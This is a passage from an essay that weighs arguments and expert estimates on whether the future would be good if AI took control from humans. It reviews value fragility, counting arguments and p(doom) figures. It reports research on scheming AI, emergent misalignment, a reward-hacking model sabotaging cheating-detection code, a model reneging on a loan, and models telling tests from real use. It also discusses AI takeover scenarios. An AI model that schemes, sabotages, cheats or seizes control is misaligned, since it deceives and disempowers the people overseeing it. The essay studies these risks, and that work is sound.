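In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that so few sets of answers would be good because losing one important value could make the whole future worthless. An AI that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another AI might fill the universe with minds that feel they have made a discovery or helped a friend, when they have done neither. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't certain this is possible. He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose lives he couldn't understand, so he isn't just objecting to strangeness.

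Trying new things is useful only up to a point, so an intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily dislike repetition. A factory owner tests several ways of making a bolt and then uses the best one ten million times. Yudkowsky expects most AIs to treat experiences in the same way.

The argument depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things make a future good, and each gets a score from 0 to 100%.

| Future | Total value if the scores multiply | Total value if they average |
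|---|---|---|
| Nine things perfect, one missing | 0% | 90% |
| All ten at 95% | 60% | 95% |

Yudkowsky's argument works only if the scores multiply for at least a few of the ten. That's plausible for consciousness, since nothing else may matter if nobody experiences it. It's much less plausible for humour, because a universe without jokes would be worse but could still be worth having.

Grace objects that training doesn't usually leave one thing out altogether. A human face without a nose looks very wrong, but that doesn't mean AI can't draw faces. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A model that learns from a huge number of examples makes smaller mistakes, and the faces it draws nearly always have noses. Grace would expect something like the second row of the table.

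She also points out that humans disagree with each other about values, and probably still would after long reflection. If you would be fairly happy for another person's values to shape the long-term future, an AI's values don't have to match yours perfectly either. That's a reasonable standard, but people usually behave well partly because others can punish them, so we know less about how well an ordinary person would behave if nobody could ever stop them.

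Besides recognising good futures, an AI in control would search an enormous number of possible futures for the one it rated highest, so small errors in its ratings could have large effects. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, give an example of this, though they use it to make a different point. A hospital's AI generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it can choose from enough plans, they expect it to pick one like constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating. They argue that such a system wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrator to prevent lawsuits, which is probably right, but patients would still go without the operations they need.

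So fragility is a serious worry about an AI that pushes its values to extremes, and a smaller one about an AI that prefers futures similar to those people already like.

### Several answers to one question

Even if good goals are rare, it doesn't follow that a good outcome is improbable. The principle of indifference gives a good future a probability of 1/2 if we list only good and bad outcomes, 1/3 if we list extinction, survival in poverty and flourishing, and one in a million if we count goals as above. If we instead gave each of eight billion people an independent 50% chance of survival, about half would survive, and the chance of extinction would be practically zero.

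The same problem arises in much simpler cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if all areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it's 1/8. We would need to know how the factory works to choose between these answers.

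But some ways of dividing the possibilities are clearly worse than others. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines having a playing card in his pocket. The chance that it's the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. Someone could instead divide the cards into threes, fours and everything else, and then into clubs and other suits, but nobody would find the resulting 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 convincing.

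Huemer proposes choosing between divisions by giving equal probabilities to the possibilities that explain the others. For example, somebody draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and leaves it off otherwise. The marble's color explains whether the lamp is on, so each color gets a probability of 1/3. The chance that the lamp is on is therefore 1/3, not the 1/2 we'd get by treating on and off as equally likely.

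By this rule, we can't defend giving equal probabilities to good and bad futures, or to extinction, poverty and flourishing, because these outcomes depend on what the AI wants, just as the lamp depends on the marble. Counting goals is more defensible because goals help to explain outcomes. But training helps to explain goals, so by the same rule we should consider training too. We know that developers use human writing and reward particular kinds of behaviour, which gives us reasons to favour some goals over others, so the principle of indifference no longer applies.

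Belrose and Pope reject the principle altogether. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. They also doubt that goals explain what an AI does. An AI may have only a large collection of learned habits, which people summarise by saying it has a goal. If so, counting its possible goals is like counting the states of the lamp.

An example from physics shows why counting possibilities isn't enough to find a probability. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and we want the chance that they share a state. If we can tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements, and they share a state in two, so the chance is 1/2. If we can't, there are only three arrangements (both in the first state, both in the second, or one in each), and the chance is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the chance is zero. According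 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second rule, electrons follow the third, and no known particle follows the first. Physicists couldn't have worked this out by reasoning from ignorance alone.

A pessimist can still reply that good goals would be rare in almost any list that nobody had designed to favour them. A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* makes this point by imagining a huge neural network filled with random numbers. Some settings of those numbers would produce a superintelligence, but hardly any would produce a friendly one. The post's author answers that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet legs are common among real animals, because evolution favours them.

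The commenter largely accepts that the details of training matter most. For illustration, he gives a random superintelligent network about a one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, a network that has learned from human text about a 20% chance, and one that has had further training perhaps 50%. If evidence about training can change the estimate this much, the original count contributes very little to it.

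Someone who is very uncertain about AI and distrusts all these numbers can still reject the most extreme answers. Critics of the principle recommend giving no probability in cases of complete ignorance, or else a range that could run from 0 to 1. But the commenter asks us to imagine being offered a bet while safe in a separate reality. We win a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and lose one cent if it does. Almost anyone would take the bet, so they must think survival has at least a small chance.

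### Making a car out of metal

Grace makes a similar point to the one about legs. There are an enormous number of ways to arrange a lump of metal, and almost none of them is a car. But people make millions of cars every year, because they don't arrange metal at random. She thinks the large number of possible sets of values is therefore a bad reason to conclude that an AI's values will probably be bad.

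*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, compares counting arguments with the creationist claim that life couldn't have evolved because so few possible proteins do anything useful. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats training as a random draw. There are good methods for finding rare things when we can tell that we have found them. Evolution discards animals that don't work, and carmakers can test-drive a car. But nobody can safely test what a superintelligence does once it has control of the world.

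Belrose and Pope's main objection to counting arguments concerns overfitting, which happens when a neural network gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000

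which has more than 430 million digits. The 992 examples rule out most of these assignments, but the number left also has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of them give wrong answers to new problems. If training picked one of them at random, the network would be hopeless at addition. In practice, such networks learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

In another experiment, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately built bad networks, which got nearly all their training examples right but did about as well as a coin toss on new ones. Many of these bad networks were close to the one that ordinary training found, yet that one got 98.5% of the new examples right.

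These results show that more numerous possibilities are not necessarily more probable. They are less reassuring about an AI's values, because researchers had spent years looking for methods that work well on new examples and could check whether they had succeeded. The new examples were also much like the old ones, whereas having power over everyone on Earth would be unlike anything in an AI's training.

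### Many goals, one set of training data

The pessimists' argument is better when limited to goals that would lead to good behaviour in training. For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. An AI pursuing either "get the coin" or "go right" would have earned full marks in training. But the AI made this mistake much less often when the coin was somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels.

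In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith applies this reasoning to AI that pretends to share people's goals so that it can gain power later. His "strict" counting argument is that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would behave well in order to achieve that goal later. So there are more possible schemers than honest AIs that do well in training, and training will probably produce a schemer unless something favours honesty.

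Belrose and Pope's addition example works well against this version, because the same kind of reasoning would lead us to expect overfitting. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version. He argues that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still do well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that people could have said the same about overfitting.

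They could have, and it would have been a sensible reason to run the experiments. The hazy argument justifies a chance of bad values large enough to worry about, but not a 99% chance. Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some models can already distinguish tests from real use, so they can notice at least some of the signs a schemer would look for.

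Belrose and Pope borrow another example of behaviour that fits many goals from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at flies might be aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a normal pond, both goals lead to the same meals. Belrose and Pope conclude that evolution and AI training only need to produce good behaviour in the situations a creature or system is likely to meet. That's true for frogs in normal ponds, but the frog's goal would matter a great deal if somebody filled the pond with small black pellets.

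### What values trained models have acquired

The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien preferences without giving a testable theory. Researchers can at least test whether current models have alien preferences. In *Values in the Wild*, Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used Claude to analyse about 308,000 of its conversations with users. They found 3,307 values in its replies, and the most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance, probably because users had bypassed its safeguards.

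The values Claude expressed are roughly those Anthropic was trying to instil, and are nothing like a random selection from all possible goals. But Claude expressed them while talking to people who could stop using it, and an AI that only pretended to be helpful would have produced similar conversations.

Other experiments show that good behaviour can disappear after training on a narrow task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The wider bad behaviour didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

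Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found something similar in a more realistic setting. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, but also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider bad behaviour, though the model still cheated.

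So what a model learns from an action seems to depend on what kind of character would take that action. A minor change in training affected many of the models' apparent values at once, which weakens Grace's hope that mistakes will be small. The results also count against the idea that values are a random draw, because the models behaved like villains in human stories and researchers found a simple change that mostly prevented it. But villainous values aren't necessarily better for us than random ones, since an AI that wanted paperclips would have no reason to be cruel.

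The evidence from 2026 also suggests that good behaviour depends on the situation. Claude Opus 4.6 took no forbidden shortcuts in the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. But a case study from November 2026, reposted in LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*, describes the same model breaking a promise to repay a loan of 5,000 units of play money. Its long-term goal was to earn as much play money as possible on the prediction market Manifold. According to an account that another copy of the model wrote from summaries of the logs, the borrower lost most of the money on risky bets and then deliberately refused to repay the loan.

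This is one person's interpretation of one case, and no real money was involved. It's still a warning against relying on short tests, because the model had time to get into trouble and a reason to keep what it had borrowed. As the attack on Hugging Face also suggested, current models seem to have learned a lot about human values without reliably acting on them. People could still stop the AI in all of these experiments.

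### How control was lost

Losing control to an AI is evidence about that AI's values, so evidence about AI in general isn't enough to estimate the chance of a good outcome if control is lost. An AI with bad values would usually have more reason to seize power, since people would try to stop it from getting what it wanted. An AI with good values would usually be reluctant to override people. So an AI that has taken over is probably less friendly than a typical AI. If people handed over control freely, there may be no reason to think this.

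Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures with superintelligence. The AI has good values in 600 of them and bad values in 400. An AI with good values has a 5% chance of taking over and a 40% chance of being given control voluntarily by humans. An AI with bad values has a 40% chance of taking over and a 30% chance of being given control.

| What happens | Futures with good values | Futures with bad values | Share with good values |
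|---|---|---|---|
| The AI takes over | 30 | 160 | 16% |
| People hand over control | 240 | 120 | 67% |
| Humans keep control | 330 | 120 | 73% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. We multiply the original odds of good values by how much likelier a takeover is with good values than with bad ones:

(600 / 400) × (5% / 40%) = 0.1875

A takeover therefore lowers the chance of good values from 60% to about 16% (odds of 0.1875 to 1), while a voluntary handover raises it to 67%. Humans lose control in 550 of the futures, and the AI has good values in 270 of those, or 49%. People who agree about how AI training works could still disagree greatly about P(good if lost) if they expected humans to lose control in different ways.

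How strongly a takeover suggests that an AI has bad values depends on its reasons for taking over. If an AI with good values would often take control to prevent a nuclear war, a takeover would be weaker evidence of bad values. A superintelligence with bad values might still spare humans, because doing so would use so little of its resources. The future could also go badly after a handover to an AI with good values. For example, an AI that only wants to follow instructions might help companies compete until most people have no income or influence.

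A handover is also less reassuring if people can't tell good AI from bad. If AI with bad values were just as good at winning people's trust, it would receive control in 40% of the futures where AI has bad values, instead of 30%. There would then be 240 good handovers and 160 bad ones, so 60% would be good, the same share as before any handover. A handover also isn't evidence of good values if people hand over control only because their competitors have, since they would do so whatever the AI's values were. It is evidence only if people could have refused and were more likely to refuse an AI with bad values.

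## What past cases, models and expert estimates give as probabilities

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) quotes estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different events, such as extinction, takeover or any permanent disaster, over different periods. Very few published figures give the chance of a good future if humans lose control, and most of those assume that the AI in charge has bad values.

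### Half of the megafauna

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff estimated a prior from reference classes, which are groups of cases comparable to the arrival of superhuman AI. He gave most weight to the arrival of a newly intelligent species. His other classes include inventions that people once feared, defective products, the power of governments and companies, and threats such as asteroids. His averages range from about 0.03% to 4% for the probability of human extinction by 2070, and from 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control.

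The figure for resources is an expected share, not the probability that humans lose control. A figure of 20% could mean that AI is certain to get a fifth of everything while humans keep the rest, or that AI has a one in five chance of getting everything.

As humans spread around the world, half of the species of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out soon after humans arrived. If superhuman AI affected us as humans affected those animals, our chance of extinction would be 50%.

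But humans may be an unusual case. There are eight living species of great ape, including us, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the other seven has caused an extinction. So the average great ape species has wiped out

50% / 8 = 6.25%

of the megafauna. There are about 450 species of primate, and the average for those is

50% / 450 ≈ 0.11%

These three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in whether we treat AI as resembling humans, great apes or primates. Counting genera (groups of closely related species) gives different figures again. About 67% of megafauna genera died out, which becomes 17% when divided by the four great ape genera and 0.9% when divided by the 72 primate genera.

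Evidence about cumulative culture suggests that humans became dangerous by passing a threshold that no other ape has passed. If so, dividing by eight is hard to justify, because gorillas are no better evidence about superintelligence than mice are. But the 50% is also hard to justify unless AI would have as great an advantage over us as humans had over the megafauna, which couldn't see humans coming or plan a defence.

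The megafauna extinctions took place over tens of thousands of years, so AI could match them by 2070 only if it moved much faster. In his fifty-year estimates, Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would cause extinctions at the speed of a biological species, which makes the risk from the human comparison practically zero. He gives the other half to the assumption that the pace depends on how much computation has taken place, in which case fifty years is more than enough time.

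### Two averages

Most of the gap between 0.03% and 4% comes from the choice of average. Take the three figures for megafauna species. Their ordinary mean is

(50% + 6.25% + 0.11%) / 3 ≈ 18.8%

Freitas-Groff also uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities. The odds against extinction are 1 to 1, 15 to 1 and 899 to 1, so their geometric mean is

∛(1 × 15 × 899) ≈ 24

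Odds of 24 to 1 against equal a probability of 4%. Across all his reference classes, the probability of extinction within fifty years has an arithmetic mean of 3.75% and a geometric mean of 0.032%.

The ordinary mean is easier to defend here. If we don't know which of the three classes AI belongs to and give each a one-third chance, the overall probability is the ordinary mean, 18.8%. A geometric mean is better suited to combining several people's rough guesses at the same number. Tiny values also have an enormous effect on it, and a single zero makes it zero, so Freitas-Groff had to replace his zeros with larger numbers. His classes and weights therefore support a figure closer to 4% than to 0.03%.

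His averages for control include a weighted mean of 30.5% for AI's future share of the economy, which is lower than any of the estimates it is based on (34.3% to 69.3%). The weights probably don't add up to 1, so his overall estimate of 16% may be too low. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

The class of frightening inventions shows another difficulty. Humans have never gone extinct, so the observed frequency is zero, but nobody should conclude that extinction is impossible. Freitas-Groff starts with a prior that has the same effect as adding half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes it is then

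0.5 / (n + 1)

This gives about a 6% chance of failure after seven inventions without one, and 0.6% after eighty, so the estimate depends on how many inventions we count as threatening. The clean record is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a failure.

Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep offering a class that supports the answer it already had. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results can still suggest a reasonable range. He also usefully points out that the exercise at least reveals which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low figure. For instance, the more seriously people take what humans did to animals as a comparison, the more they should worry about AI. The spread is less informative, because it depends on which classes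 he happened to think of.

### The gorillas that recovered

Losing control can also end better than it did for the extinct megafauna. In the early 1980s, about 250 mountain gorillas lived in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, and conservationists feared they would soon die out. By 2016 there were about 600. Rangers remove snares, vets treat injured gorillas, and tourists pay a lot to see them. In 2018 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

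Grauer's gorillas, which live in the lowlands nearby, did much worse. Their numbers fell by more than half between the 1990s and the 2010s, as war, mining and hunting reached their forests. Humans had power over both kinds of gorilla and the same advantage in intelligence over each. The gorillas fared differently because of what people wanted from them and whether anyone could enforce their protection.

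Counting only living species overstates how often a species survives losing control to a more intelligent one, because it leaves out the extinct ones. The seven other great ape species are still here, but Neanderthals, who were much closer to us than gorillas are, disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. All seven surviving ape species are endangered or critically endangered.

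Even after recovering, mountain gorillas number only about a thousand, in two areas of forest. The human equivalent would be a few thousand people in a well-run park, which might be good for those people but would be a terrible loss by broader human values. The case supports the idea that slight concern can keep a weaker species alive, but it isn't evidence of how likely an AI would be to have that concern.

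### Counting thought

Another way to estimate the probability of disaster is to divide the route to it into steps and estimate each one. In a 2023 talk, Katja Grace did this by treating thinking as a resource, like petrol. She expected AI to eventually do far more thinking than humans, and asked how much of it would serve bad goals.

She guessed that agents would do 28% of AI's thinking and could use half of it for their own purposes. They would also gain control of 20% of the thinking done by other AI systems. Half of the agents would have bad goals, meaning that they wanted a future we would dislike or wanted the resources we need for a good one. The share of AI's thinking that serves bad goals is then

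(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 ≈ 14%

An average of 14% could mean that bad goals get a little of the thinking in every possible world, or most of it in a few. Grace therefore replaced the single guesses with ranges and compared the share of thinking that serves bad goals with the share that serves good futures, which might also be small because people put their effort into many different things. Bad goals got more of the thinking than good ones in 27% of her possible worlds.

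She lowered this to about 18% because AI systems with different bad goals might get in each other's way, and because thinking isn't the only useful resource. If people own the property and AI can't earn money, even a very clever AI may not become powerful. Her final figure for doom was 19%, though she warned that she had made up the numbers and might change her estimate the next day.

The 28% figure now looks low because companies sell agents that carry out long tasks. Raising it to 60%, with everything else the same, would increase the share of thinking that serves bad goals from 14% to 19%. The increase is fairly small because in Grace's model agents can also take over the thinking of systems that aren't agents.

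She guesses that half of AI agents would have bad goals, so the closest figure in her model to a chance of a good future without human control is 50%. But that figure is for an AI agent chosen at random, and an agent that had seized control would probably be worse than average.

### Six premises

Carlsmith gives probabilities for six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

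| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands its strategic situation, at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that seeks power but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
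| AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In 2022 he raised his own estimate from 5%, which people still quote, to above 10%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* worried that readers remember only the lowest number when researchers publish a range.

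Carlsmith's last premise gives the most direct estimate of how a loss of control would turn out. It leaves only a 5% chance that permanent disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe. But this estimate assumes the earlier premises, in which the AI has already ignored its makers' wishes, caused enormous damage and taken power from nearly everyone. A person could accept the 5% and still think catastrophe much less likely if an AI received power peacefully.

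Changing the probability of the last premise also has a limited effect on the total. Lowering it from 95% to 50% would reduce Carlsmith's original estimate from about 5% to 2.7%.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Critics say that multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a figure that is too low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. Grace accepted that her own estimate probably committed it. People rarely like to say that they are 95% sure of a claim about the future, and a modest 80% feels safer. Over six steps the difference is large:

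0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, many precautions must have failed, and we should be less confident in the remaining ones. Someone who judges every step by how the world looks today will give probabilities that are too low. A list of steps also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's list, for example, leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power.

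However, the same bias can make the risk look too large. If someone lists six things that must all go right for humanity to do well and gives each an 80% chance, the probability of a good outcome is only 26%, and disaster seems likely. The method is biased against whichever outcome we divide into many necessary steps.

Carlsmith checked his estimate by dividing the problem into three premises instead of six, and again got about 5%. This is weak support, as he acknowledges, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. An estimate from someone who hadn't seen his first answer would be a better check.

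### The same risk of doom with different futures

Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities, which makes their model simpler and closer to the question of what happens after control is lost. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within the chosen period. The second, p₂, is the chance that it then takes over. The third, p₃, is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. The fourth, p₄, is the chance that an AI with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change, and eventually causes a disaster. Their formula is

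p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, the result is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

In this model, the chance that humans lose control is p₁p₂. The chance of a good future if they do is

(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

because the AI must have good goals at first and still have suitable ones later. Growiec and Prettner made up several scenarios to match well-known people's published estimates of doom. They warn that nobody should attribute the four inputs to those people. Three of the scenarios give similar chances of doom for very different reasons.

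| Scenario | P(lost) | P(good if lost) | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 80% | 81% | 15% |

The model's definition of "takeover" usefully includes cases where people voluntarily hand over decisions to save money or keep up with competitors, so P(good if lost) covers gradual disempowerment as well as a seizure of power. A disadvantage is that the model counts any AI with misaligned goals as a disaster, even one that cares mostly about other things but lets people live well because doing so takes almost none of its resources. The model also excludes existential risks from AI that don't involve an AI takeover, such as a tyranny run by humans with obedient machines.

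### How many people would survive?

In 2023, Paul Christiano published estimates that separate AI takeover from death and other disasters. They mostly concern the first ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die because of the takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
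| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | 46% |

The 46% total is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. The 11% is left out because the 22% for takeover already includes it. Christiano said that his answers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. He thought the takeover risk would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, so his 22% assumes that people do try.

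We can work out what he thought would happen after a takeover from the rule

P(A if B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies that a takeover would kill most humans about half the time. The 11% can be divided by the 22% because deaths from a takeover require a takeover, and because he expected nearly all takeovers to happen within the ten years that the 11% covers.

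Dividing other pairs of figures can give misleading results. Christiano's total chance that most humans die is 20%, but 9 of those 20 percentage points involve no takeover, so dividing the 20% by his 22% chance of takeover, which gives 91%, doesn't give the chance that a takeover kills most humans. It would be a worse mistake to divide Freitas-Groff's 4% for extinction by his 16% for control of resources and get a 25% chance that losing control kills us, because the 16% isn't a probability of losing control at all.

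A person who replied to Christiano reached similar figures with a different method. He thought it 40% likely that AI would become able to take over the world before anyone solved alignment, and 60% likely that alignment would come first. After allowing for misuse and reserving a third of his probability for outcomes outside his categories, he put the chance of takeover at 24%. In about half of the takeovers he imagined, many humans lived fairly reasonable lives.

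Humanity could survive without having a good future. Christiano counts every AI takeover as a way of irreversibly messing up the future, though he says some might not be objectively terrible. He defines takeover to include only cases where people failed to build AI that shares their values or cares a lot about helping them. This leaves out the most hopeful cases, so he isn't claiming that the future would always be bad without humans in control.

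His figures are also easy to misquote. Growiec and Prettner list his p(doom) as about 50%, and they say the term usually means human extinction this century. The closest of his 2023 figures is 46%, but that was for the future being ruined in any way, and his figure for most humans dying was 20%. Growiec and Prettner also cite Toby Ord's 2020 estimates, one in six overall and one in ten for AI, as chances of human extinction. Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which also includes permanent disasters that people survive.

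Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This warning is about when humans might lose control, and doesn't imply any particular change in how many people he expects to die afterwards.

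### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI seized effectively all power. In that case, he expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt thinks that humans would die as a by-product of industrial growth unless the AI had some reason to prevent it. For example, its factories might produce enough heat to boil the oceans. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small reason to keep us alive. It might care about us slightly, or expect aliens or other AI systems to reward it for sparing us.

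A small reason might not be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to accept even a month's delay, and several AIs in an industrial race might each fear falling behind. An AI might also simply never get round to helping us, just as large organisations neglect cheap tasks that have little to do with their main work. He gives such problems a 20% chance, so small reasons exist and are enough in about

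0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

of cases. He then allows for AI that cares a lot about keeping humans alive or doesn't want rapid industrial growth. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction for AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He adds another 5 for killing that helps the AI to win or keep power. Together these come to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die:

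0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt counts a few strange outcomes as deaths, such as an AI rewiring someone's brain without permission so that they enthusiastically approve of it. This seems right for estimating how many people would get what they want, but it makes the figure hard to compare with ordinary estimates of deaths.

The weakest part of the calculation is the 85%. One commenter, who accepted much of the reasoning, put the chance that an AI would care about us even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that developers good enough at alignment to make an AI care would probably have prevented the takeover. With a figure that low, extinction would be the most likely result of a misaligned takeover.

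Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates both come to about half, but they aren't independent, because both men rely heavily on the argument that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources. Anyone who rejects that argument, or who thinks an AI would have no concern for us at all, has reason to reject both figures.

They are also compatible with Carlsmith's much gloomier 5%, because they answer a different question.

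| Estimate | What has already happened | Outcome | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI has disempowered nearly everyone | No existential catastrophe | 5% |
| Christiano | AI that doesn't share our values has taken over | Most humans survive | About 50% |
| Redwood Research | Misaligned AI has seized all power | Humans avoid extinction | About 75% |
| Growiec and Prettner, with every input at 50% | AI has taken over, perhaps with human consent | A good future | 25% |

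For example, someone could think that humans would avoid extinction in 75 out of 100 takeovers, but that only five would leave most of the future's value intact. In the other 70, at least some people would survive, but most of the future's value would be lost. Greenblatt expects the long-term future to be much less good after a misaligned takeover, even if humans survive.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

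The largest surveys come from AI Impacts. Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organization's *FAQ*. One question asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

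Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while very high answers from a minority of researchers raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% at least 25%.

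These numbers are already old, because the researchers answered before most of the recent progress in AI agents and long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AI Impacts sent invitations to almost 20,000 email addresses of people who had published in leading venues, and about 10% replied. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in those venues.

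Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% for a similar question before the discussion began. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than others, and the question also asked them to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Other researchers, asked only about cases caused by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Both medians can't be right, because the broader event includes the narrower one. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

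A similar inconsistency appears in the 2024 forecasts. Portfolio reports that researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought these questions through.

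Critics add that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. They are right, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. But even if 10% isn't a reliable measurement of the risk, the surveys are good evidence that concern isn't confined to a few campaigners.

We can't use the surveys to estimate the chance of a good outcome if humans lose control to AI. The survey question covers extinction and disempowerment that is about as bad, so it leaves out a peaceful future under a kind AI. It also includes extinction in a war that humans fight with AI weapons, which could happen without humans losing control to AI.

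### Superforecasters and smaller disasters

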